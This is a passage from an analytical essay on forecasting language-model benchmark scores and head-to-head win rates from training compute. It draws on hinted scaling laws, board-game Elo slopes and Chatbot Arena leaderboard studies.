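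*Hinted Scaling Laws* reports an extreme forecasting error with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Each model made ten attempts at 60 AIME problems. A logistic curve fitted to the two smallest models, with 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters, predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

Most of that error probably came from luck. A separate measurement with over 4,000 attempts per problem put the two small models at 0.18% and 0.67%, or about one and four correct answers in 600 attempts. A logistic curve through these more precise scores predicts about 22% for the large model, which is still too high, but only by about ten points.

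The same problem affected forecasts for Marin's Delphi suite. The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, scored 25.9% on GSM8K, while every model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%. A logistic curve fitted to models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models with up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error by only one point. A curve fitted to just the three smallest models gave a forecast that was too high. Since dropping a few models reversed the direction of the error, the scores contained too little information to determine the curve.

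*Hinted Scaling Laws* addresses this by making the benchmark easier in controlled steps. It uses a worked solution to each problem and gives the model some help from it, in one of three ways:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of the solution.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, which can see the solution, influence the choice of each token.

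The amount of help is the hint level, H, and H = 0 is the original benchmark. Scores rise smoothly with H, even for models that score near zero without help. The researchers can therefore fit one curve to every model at every hint level:

score = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁x + β₂H + β₃))

Here x is the logarithm of compute (or of the parameter count, for families where compute is unknown), and σ is the logistic function. A and B are the curve's upper and lower limits, and F is the flat score that the weakest models get. Setting H to 0 gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

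Because x and H are combined in a weighted sum, one unit of help has the same effect as β₂/β₁ orders of magnitude of compute. Without hints, Delphi's GSM8K scores stay near the floor until 10²² FLOP. With half of the solution's words visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward scores above 7%, so results from models with about a thousandth of the compute can help estimate where the curve lies.

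The median error in forecasting the score of a family's largest model fell from 21 points with ordinary logistic curves to 4.3 with hints, across GSM8K, AIME and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions). The forecast with hints was more accurate in 17 of 19 comparisons. It was off by 3 points when based on the same two small Qwen2.5 models that had produced the 88-point error. On Delphi, logit mixing came within 3 points of the correct score using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP.

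Extra training runs also made the forecasts more accurate. The original Delphi suite had only one run for most compute budgets, so a single lucky or unlucky run could tilt the whole curve. The researchers trained more models from different random starting points and averaged the results at each budget. The logit-mixing forecasts had a mean error of 3.3 points with these averages, compared with 10.2 points with only the original run at each budget.

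A hint improves forecasts only if it reveals differences in skill between models. As a control, the researchers gave models credit for the right answer a fixed share of the time. This raised every score but did not improve the forecasts, because all models that score zero without help still get identical scores. Masking and truncation were also inaccurate on long extrapolations for Delphi, where one gave forecasts well below the true score and the other well above it. Their average did well partly because these errors cancelled.

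The evidence is also limited to five model families, of which only Delphi was designed as a scaling suite with one data recipe. The method needs several smaller models from the same family, so it is more useful to a developer planning its next model than to an outsider comparing closed ones.

### What Delphi's own forecasts did differently

Marin forecast Delphi's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K as well as its loss. According to Marin's model card, the team used the small Delphi models only for the first step, from compute to the probabilities a model gives to the correct answers. For the second step, from those probabilities to a score, it fitted an S-curve to its own earlier models and models from other developers. It could not have fitted this curve to the small Delphi models, because below about 10²¹ FLOP their scores stay near chance even while the probabilities improve.

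*Hinted Scaling Laws* tested the two-step method on GSM8K with and without outside models. When it fitted both steps to small Delphi models alone, the forecast stayed close to zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. Even an accurate loss prediction could not have prevented this, because the second step was fitted only to scores near zero.

Adding eleven outside models fixed the S-curve, leaving errors in the loss forecast as the weak point. These errors have a large effect because the largest Delphi model is near the steepest part of the curve.

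The error of 16 to 24 points therefore came from a version of the method that Marin didn't use. But Marin's card for the largest model lists no error for the benchmark forecasts, and the 0.2% error in its loss forecast is not evidence that the benchmark forecasts were equally accurate.

A curve fitted to outside models may not apply to the new model, because those models were trained on different data. The method also requires some outside models to be as good as the one being forecast, which can't happen when a developer is training a model better than any public one. It therefore works better for a trailing developer than for a leader, and an analyst using it to compare the two would have less reason to trust the leader's forecast.

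### Sudden jumps

Some scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply. Schaeffer argues that all-or-nothing scoring of long answers creates many of these "emergent" jumps, and that a measure that gives partial credit would show steady progress instead.

Changing the measure doesn't remove every jump. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that performance on some tasks improves only after pretraining loss falls below a threshold. Lourie and colleagues cite work that calls some breakthroughs "stubbornly emergent". Schaeffer's argument also can't explain the jump that Bhagia's team saw with single-letter answers.

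Both explanations are probably right for some benchmarks. The results with hints favour gradual progress on mathematics problems. When given part of a solution, larger Delphi models generally outscored smaller ones even where both scored near zero without help, so the larger models had already learned something useful. But the fitted curve still has a flat stretch at H = 0, so skill can improve smoothly while the score that users see rises suddenly. The experiments don't cover tasks that have no worked solution to reveal.

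When comparing two models, where a jump in ability occurs matters more than why it occurs. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has a reducible loss of 0.095 nats. If an ability appeared when reducible loss fell below 0.08 nats, reaching it would take 2.6 times as much compute. A model trained with three times the compute would then have the ability and the original model would not, although their losses would differ by only 0.017 nats.

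Small errors in the threshold change the required compute a lot. With a threshold of 0.09 nats, the developer would need only 1.4 times the compute, and with 0.07 nats, 5.6 times. Usually nobody can locate a threshold that precisely before a model has crossed it.

Forecasting a benchmark score requires particular caution if scores stay at chance across several model sizes while the loss on correct answers keeps falling. A partial-credit measure can show that the models are improving, but not when the score will start to rise. It is better to report separate forecasts for a jump below the leader's compute level and a jump above it, since an average of the two would describe neither outcome.

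### Equal or lower loss without better performance

Mayilvahanan's finding that models with equal loss perform alike applies to models trained on the same data. *Hinted Scaling Laws* cites research in which lower or equal loss was a poor predictor of performance for reasons other than differences in training data.

In 2023, Hong Liu, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues reported that models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks. They attributed this to implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to settle on one of many solutions with the same loss. Mayilvahanan's team found almost no effect from training settings, so this may be a minor problem for models trained in the usual ways. But that team measured loss on correct answers rather than performance after fine-tuning, so the two results don't directly conflict.

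Overtraining could matter more for comparisons between developers. Jacob Springer, Sachin Goyal and colleagues reported in 2025 that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. A developer with a large compute lead might use it to train a model of the same size for longer. The Chinchilla formula would always predict a lower loss, but the finished assistant could be no better, or even worse. A developer can check this by fine-tuning several checkpoints from one run with the same recipe and seeing whether the later ones still perform better. An outsider can do this only if the developer has released the checkpoints.

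Larger models sometimes do worse even with the same recipe, a pattern called inverse scaling. Ian McKenzie and colleagues documented examples in 2023, and other researchers have found scores that fall and then recover as models grow.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* reports that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 2.6% on 176 HLE questions, while the 32-billion-parameter model scored 2.4%. With 1,024 attempts at each question, the difference is too large to be explained by sampling noise in the models' answers, but it is too small to matter in practice and might reverse on other questions. The larger model had 21 times as many parameters and scored no higher, so this test would be useless for measuring its lead.

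The paper also checked whether loss could rank models from different families. For each benchmark, it took seven models with scores near zero and ranked them by their loss on worked solutions. It then compared this ranking with the true one on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.33 on AIME, about as good as for a ranking based on two attempts at each problem. On HLE, it was −0.05.

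The comparisons were deliberately hard, with true scores less than one point apart on AIME and less than two points apart on HLE. It was also unclear what "better" meant, since on HLE, ranking the models by average score and by whether any of 50 attempts succeeded gave almost unrelated orders, with an agreement of 0.05.

For models in a more useful range, checking whether they share one loss-to-score trend takes little compute. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against loss for two transformer designs, using benchmarks easy enough for small models, such as ARC-Easy. Both designs fell on one trend, so a lower loss implied a better score. If two developers' models fall on separate trends, the analyst needs a separate loss-to-score curve for each developer.

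### Rival models whose scores contradict their compute

The clearest failures are among released models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* tested the models in this table on the same AIME problems, and in each pair the model with far fewer parameters scored much higher.

| Larger model | Score | Smaller model | Score | Ratio of parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 22.7% | Qwen3 4B (Alibaba) | 64.5% | 6.8 |
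| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 17.2% | Qwen3 1.7B (Alibaba) | 37.3% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 0.8% | Qwen3 600M (Alibaba) | 12.9% | 13 |

The models in the first two pairs date from 2025. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so Alibaba would have had to train its models on about seven times as many tokens as Google to use equal compute, which is unlikely. There is less doubt that Alibaba used less compute in the third pair, although Meta's model is older. If Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3 8B, the Qwen3 model would have needed 200 trillion tokens to match its compute.

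Estimating compute from these scores would be badly misleading. The gap in the first row is 1.8 logits. An analyst who assumed that AIME has the same slope as MMLU-Pro, where a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 logits, would conclude that Qwen3 4B had about 200 times the compute of Gemma 3 27B, when it probably had less compute than Gemma.

Contamination (test questions appearing in the training data) can't explain the whole score, because half of the 60 problems come from the 2026 exams, which took place after both models were released. Even if Qwen3 4B had memorised every 2025 answer, it would still have had to solve 29% of the 2026 problems to reach its total, which is more than Gemma 3 27B's average over both years. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated AIME 2025 scores, though they examined frontier models rather than small ones.

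Post-training is a better explanation. Qwen3's developers trained it to reason at length before answering, and mathematics is one of the areas where post-training adds most to a base model's score. Zhang and colleagues make the general point in their lay summary that two teams with the same budget can end up with very different models because of what they do after pretraining. But Alibaba and Google also used different pretraining data, and the scores don't show how much of the gap each difference caused. Data can produce large gaps, as it did between BLOOM-560M and phi-1.5, which were trained with nearly equal compute.

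*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) tested the effect of post-training by giving the same intensive fine-tuning to models with full pretraining, very little pretraining or none. Fully pretrained models still scored higher than those with none, but for most of the models tested, minimal pretraining closed between 25% and 84% of that gap. On tests that resemble the fine-tuning data, most of the pretraining compute may therefore add little to the score.

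The result applies less to general ability. Intensive training in one area did not reliably improve performance in another, such as from mathematics to programming, even in the fully pretrained models. The experiments, which included models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, show how a developer can score well on a chosen test with little pretraining compute, but not that the same approach could produce a broadly capable model.

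Tests on base models can fail to reveal these differences in advance. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether ordinary programming tests on ten base models from several developers predicted how their post-trained versions ranked on SWE-bench Verified. In that benchmark, a model has to fix problems in real software projects. The rank correlation ranged from 0.83 for one part of RepoBench, which tests code completion across several files, to −0.39 for HumanEval.

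The correlation of −0.39 shows that HumanEval was no use for ranking these ten models, so even a perfectly accurate forecast of base models' HumanEval scores could put the finished coding agents in the wrong order. It doesn't show that a higher HumanEval score predicts a worse result on the other test, because with only ten models a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance if the two tests were unrelated.

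Yu and colleagues propose testing base models on the work of successful agents instead. They replay an agent's solution to a programming task and run the task's tests after every code change. The first change that makes the tests pass is the decisive step. They then give the base model everything that came before that step and measure its ability in three ways.

| Measure | Rank correlation with finished models' scores |
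| --- | --- |
| Probability the base model gives to the successful change | 0.96 |
| Choosing the successful change from four options | 0.90 |
| Producing a change that passes the tests within 16 attempts | 0.99 |

These correlations are much higher than HumanEval's, but most of the improvement may come from using realistic agent work rather than from finding the decisive step. Averaging the first measure over every step already gave a correlation of 0.92. Yu and colleagues also used published SWE-bench scores where available, which developers may have measured under different conditions.

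Rank correlation measures only order, so even when it is high, these measures can indicate which base model will probably make the better coding agent but not by how many points. They also require access to the base models. For closed rivals, an analyst has to compare the finished models' scores, measured with the same prompts, tools and limits on reasoning length. The analyst should not attribute the whole difference in scores to pretraining compute.

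## From a compute ratio to Elo ratings and win rates

Finished models can also compete head to head, as when two programs play a board game, or two chatbots answer the same prompt and a person picks the better answer. Predicting the win rate from a compute ratio requires a model of how contests turn out and a measured slope relating compute to strength.

### The Bradley–Terry model and Elo

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a single number, its strength γ. The probability that A beats B is

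P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

Fogelson and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which each player holds a number of tickets equal to its strength and one random draw picks the winner. A player with three tickets beats a player with one 75% of the time.

An Elo rating, best known from chess, is the same strength on a logarithmic scale:

rating = 400 × log₁₀ γ

If Δ is A's rating minus B's, the win probability becomes

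P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every rating changes no prediction. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in the leader's favor. One logit, the unit of the earlier score gaps, equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

### From accuracies to a win rate

A simple identity connects benchmark scores to win rates. Suppose two models answer the same questions, and a model wins a question if it alone gets the right answer. Questions that both get right or both get wrong are draws and don't count. If the models' accuracies are p_A and p_B and their answers are independent, then

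odds that A wins = p_A(1 − p_B) / (p_B(1 − p_A))

This is the odds ratio of the two accuracies. For models that score 90% and 50%, the leader alone is right on 45% of questions and the trailing model alone on 5%. The odds are 9 to 1, or about 380 Elo points.

The other half of the questions are draws, so interpreting a win rate requires knowing how draws are counted. If each draw counts as half a win for both sides, the leader's win rate is 70% instead of 90%, and its lead shrinks to about 150 Elo points.

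Independence is the weak assumption, because models tend to fail on the same hard questions. With accuracies of 90% and 50%, the Elo gap depends on how the two models' correct answers overlap. If the leader solves every question the trailing model solves, it wins every question that isn't a draw, and no finite Elo gap describes the result. If the trailing model instead solves every question the leader misses, the leader wins only five questions for every one it loses, which is a gap of 280 points.

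A mixture of easy and hard questions has a similar effect. In the earlier half-easy, half-hard test, the total scores gave an odds ratio of 2.9, or 185 Elo points, instead of 9. Counting the questions that only one model gets right gives 9 to 1 again, or about 380 points. An analyst who has both models' answers should count those questions.

The identity also turns a benchmark slope into a rough win-rate slope. On MMLU-Pro, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the logit, which is equivalent to 137 Elo points. If the models' answers are independent and draws are excluded, a model with ten times its opponent's compute would win 69% of the time, and one with three times the compute would win 59%.

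### Evidence from board games

Board games give the cleanest evidence on compute and win rates, because the rules determine who won. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones used AlphaZero, an algorithm that improves a network by having it play against itself, guided by a search through possible moves. Jones varied the networks' size and training time, saved 2,800 snapshots, and played them against one another for 1,024 matches per pairing.

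On every board size, the best rating for a given amount of compute stayed at the level of random play at first, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until it levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, each tenfold increase in compute added 500 Elo points.

Jones summarises this by saying that a player with twice the compute wins about two-thirds of its games. At 500 points per tenfold increase, the exact figure is 70%, but two-thirds matches a toy model. In this model, each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. Since every number is equally likely to be the highest, a player's chance of winning is its share of all the draws. The odds of winning therefore equal the compute ratio, so a threefold lead wins 75% of games and a tenfold lead wins 91%. Jones treats the match between Hex and the toy model as a possible coincidence until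 someone finds it in other games.

Other games give a different slope. If strength grows as compute to the power a, a lead with compute ratio k wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + k^(−a))

and each tenfold increase is worth 400 × a Elo points. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and Pentago, repeating each run from six random starting points. They found an exponent of 0.55 for both games, or 220 points. By their calculation, Jones's results imply an exponent of about 1.3. They could not explain the difference, but suggest that it may come from the games themselves or from the networks, since Jones varied their depth and they did not.

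So the slope varied more than twofold between simple games, even with the same learning algorithm. The toy model's exponent of 1 lies between the two results, so it is a reasonable illustration, but this variation makes it a poor default for unmeasured systems.

Neumann and Gros also tested whether loss predicted playing strength. They measured each network's loss on positions labelled by a program that solves the game, and found that this loss predicted the growth in strength poorly. Using compute to predict loss, and then loss to predict win rate, would therefore have worked badly here.

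More resources can even make a player worse. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that in Checkers and Oware, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The players had not reached perfect play, since Oware players trained with different settings got higher ratings. In both games, many lines of play lead to a fairly small set of endings, so late positions are unusually common in the training data. The larger networks got better at these positions and worse at the early ones, which matter more.

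Win rates also depend on the compute used during play. Jones found that, on the largest Hex board, a player with a tenth of its opponent's training compute could make up the difference by searching about fifteen times as much during a game. A ratio of training compute therefore predicts a win rate only if both sides use similar amounts of compute for each move or answer.

### Measured slopes for chatbots

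In comparisons between chatbots, a person's opinion decides the winner. A lead of 50 Elo points means people prefer the leader's answer 57% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means 64%. In Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, paid raters preferred the answers of Anthropic's best model to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, which most people would call nearly even.

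An earlier Anthropic experiment gives enough detail to calculate a slope. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had contractors chat with two models at once and choose the more helpful and honest answer at each turn. They collected about 6,000 comparisons, mostly between five models with 200 million to 52 billion parameters.

Contractors preferred the 13-billion-parameter model to the 200-million-parameter one 87% of the time, a lead of 330 Elo points for 64 times the compute, or about 180 points for each tenfold increase. But they preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter one only 55% of the time, a lead of 35 points for four times the compute, or about 60 points for each tenfold increase.

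Askell and colleagues don't believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They blame the contractors, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. Overtraining probably also explains some of the change. All five models trained on 400 billion tokens, or about 2,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and only 8 for the largest. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the matched compute of the 13-billion-parameter model is about 330 times that of the smallest, rather than 64 times. The first slope then falls from 180 to about 130 points, while the second stays near 60. The slope still drops twofold, so the raters' limits remain a plausible cause.

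When Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison a few months later, the gaps between model sizes were smaller. They had changed how they sampled words from the models, and their raters had become used to better models. Either change could have reduced the gaps without any difference in the models' pretraining compute.

Newer evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. It publishes ratings based on the Bradley–Terry model. But a slope fitted to those ratings would depend heavily on guesses about the leading models' training compute.

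*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) allows one comparison within a model family. The researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's 8-billion-parameter Aya Vision model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and two variants of its 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 1059 and 1097. The larger models, with four times the parameters, scored about 18 points higher on average. Each rating has a margin of error of 20 to 30 points, so the true gain could easily be zero or twice as large.

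The table converts the better-measured slopes into win rates. The MMLU-Pro row leaves out draws.

| Contest | Elo points per tenfold compute | Win rate at 3× | Win rate at 10× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hex (Jones) | 500 | 80% | 95% |
| Toy model, odds equal to the compute ratio | 400 | 75% | 91% |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 220 | 65% | 78% |
| Chatbots, 200 million to 13 billion parameters (Askell and colleagues) | 180 | 62% | 74% |
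| MMLU-Pro questions, converted from logits | 137 | 59% | 69% |
| Chatbots, 13 to 52 billion parameters (Askell and colleagues) | 60 | 54% | 59% |

### Why preference slopes are shallow and unstable

Many prompts are too easy to separate two good models. Suppose two models answer half of all prompts equally well, so votes on those prompts are random, and the stronger model wins votes on the other half at odds of 10 to 1, which is a lead of 400 Elo points. Its overall win rate is then 70%, a lead of about 150 points. Even if it won every vote on the harder prompts, its overall win rate would be only 75%, a lead of 191 points. Careless voting also shrinks the lead, because it makes some votes random. Bai and colleagues found that their raters and Anthropic's own researchers agreed on the better answer only about 63% of the time.

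Easy prompts also make ratings depend on which opponents are available. Suppose that, under the conditions just described, A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model adds the two leads and predicts that A will beat C 85% of the time, even though A can't win more than 75%. Adding the leads worked fairly well in the data from Askell and colleagues, where the gaps between neighbouring sizes imply that the largest model would beat the smallest 87% of the time and the measured figure was 84%. But that test used one fixed set of models and one group of raters.

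On a public leaderboard, the models, voters and prompts all keep changing. Singh and colleagues estimate that Chatbot Arena had stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to voters, mostly without announcing it. If users' prompts change after a model leaves, its rating still reflects the old prompts. Arena's methods change too, though according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a public log has recorded every change since September 2025. An analyst should therefore compare ratings from the same date.

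A model's style can affect votes even when its ability stays the same. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying isn't helpful, yet the raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. If voters also like longer answers or neater formatting, a developer can gain Elo points by training a model to produce them, which takes little compute compared with pretraining.

Post-training can change a win rate as much as a large compute lead does. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model several times with the same training budget but different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. Increasing that share from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena-style prompts. That is a gain of about 200 Elo points, more than a tenfold compute lead added in either half of the 2021 experiment.

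LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The objection is fair, and 200 points may well overstate the effect on Arena itself. But the experiment still shows that a head-to-head win rate can change greatly with no change in pretraining compute.

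### Choosing the best of many entries

Developers can also raise a rating by privately testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues found 27 private Meta entries on Chatbot Arena in the weeks before the release of Llama 4. Each rating contains random error, so the highest of several ratings is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good. Publishing only the best result therefore violates the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that the results are an unbiased sample.

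The size of the effect is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena, which runs Arena, replies that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of abilities. In its own analysis, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, one that shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after release.

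A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for random error alone. With 3,000 votes in fairly even contests, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical entries would be about 14 points too high on average. The 17-point difference between the two identical Aya Vision copies is also unsurprising, since each had a margin of error of about 20 points.

The larger gain comes from versions that really differ. The two 32-billion-parameter Aya Vision variants were 38 points apart, roughly twice the average gain from quadrupling the model's size. Fresh votes wouldn't remove a real difference like this. The Decoder reports that LMArena considers it a good thing if testing helps developers find models that people like. That is a reasonable defence of the leaderboard, but the testing still makes it harder to tell what compute contributed, because a developer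 that tests 27 versions has an advantage over one that tests a single version at the same compute.

The tested version may also differ from the one the public gets. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that the experimental Llama 4 Maverick on its site was customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the publicly released version and changed its rules. It has also promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

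Singh and most of the other researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and LMArena is defending its own product, so neither side is neutral. But both accept that developers test several versions and that choosing the best one temporarily raises its rating.

### When a win-rate claim is defensible

An analyst can defend a predicted win rate if four conditions hold:

1. The slope comes from the same kind of contest, with similar prompts, judges and rules for draws. A slope from Hex doesn't apply to chatbots.
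2. Both models fall within the range of compute where someone measured the slope, and neither is close to a ceiling.
3. The models had similar data, post-training and compute per answer, or the analyst has corrected for the differences.
4. The predicted lead is clearly larger than the differences that arise at equal compute. The 38 points between the two Aya Vision variants are a reasonable minimum for chatbots until better measurements exist.

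With the two slopes from the 2021 experiment, a threefold compute lead corresponds to between 29 and 86 Elo points, so it passes the last test only if the steeper slope applies. A tenfold lead corresponds to between 60 and 180 points and passes with either slope, but the predicted win rate still ranges from 59% to 74%. For rival chatbots, the third condition usually fails as well. A claim such as "ten times the compute, so users will prefer it 91% of the time" relies on the toy model, not on measurements of chatbots.
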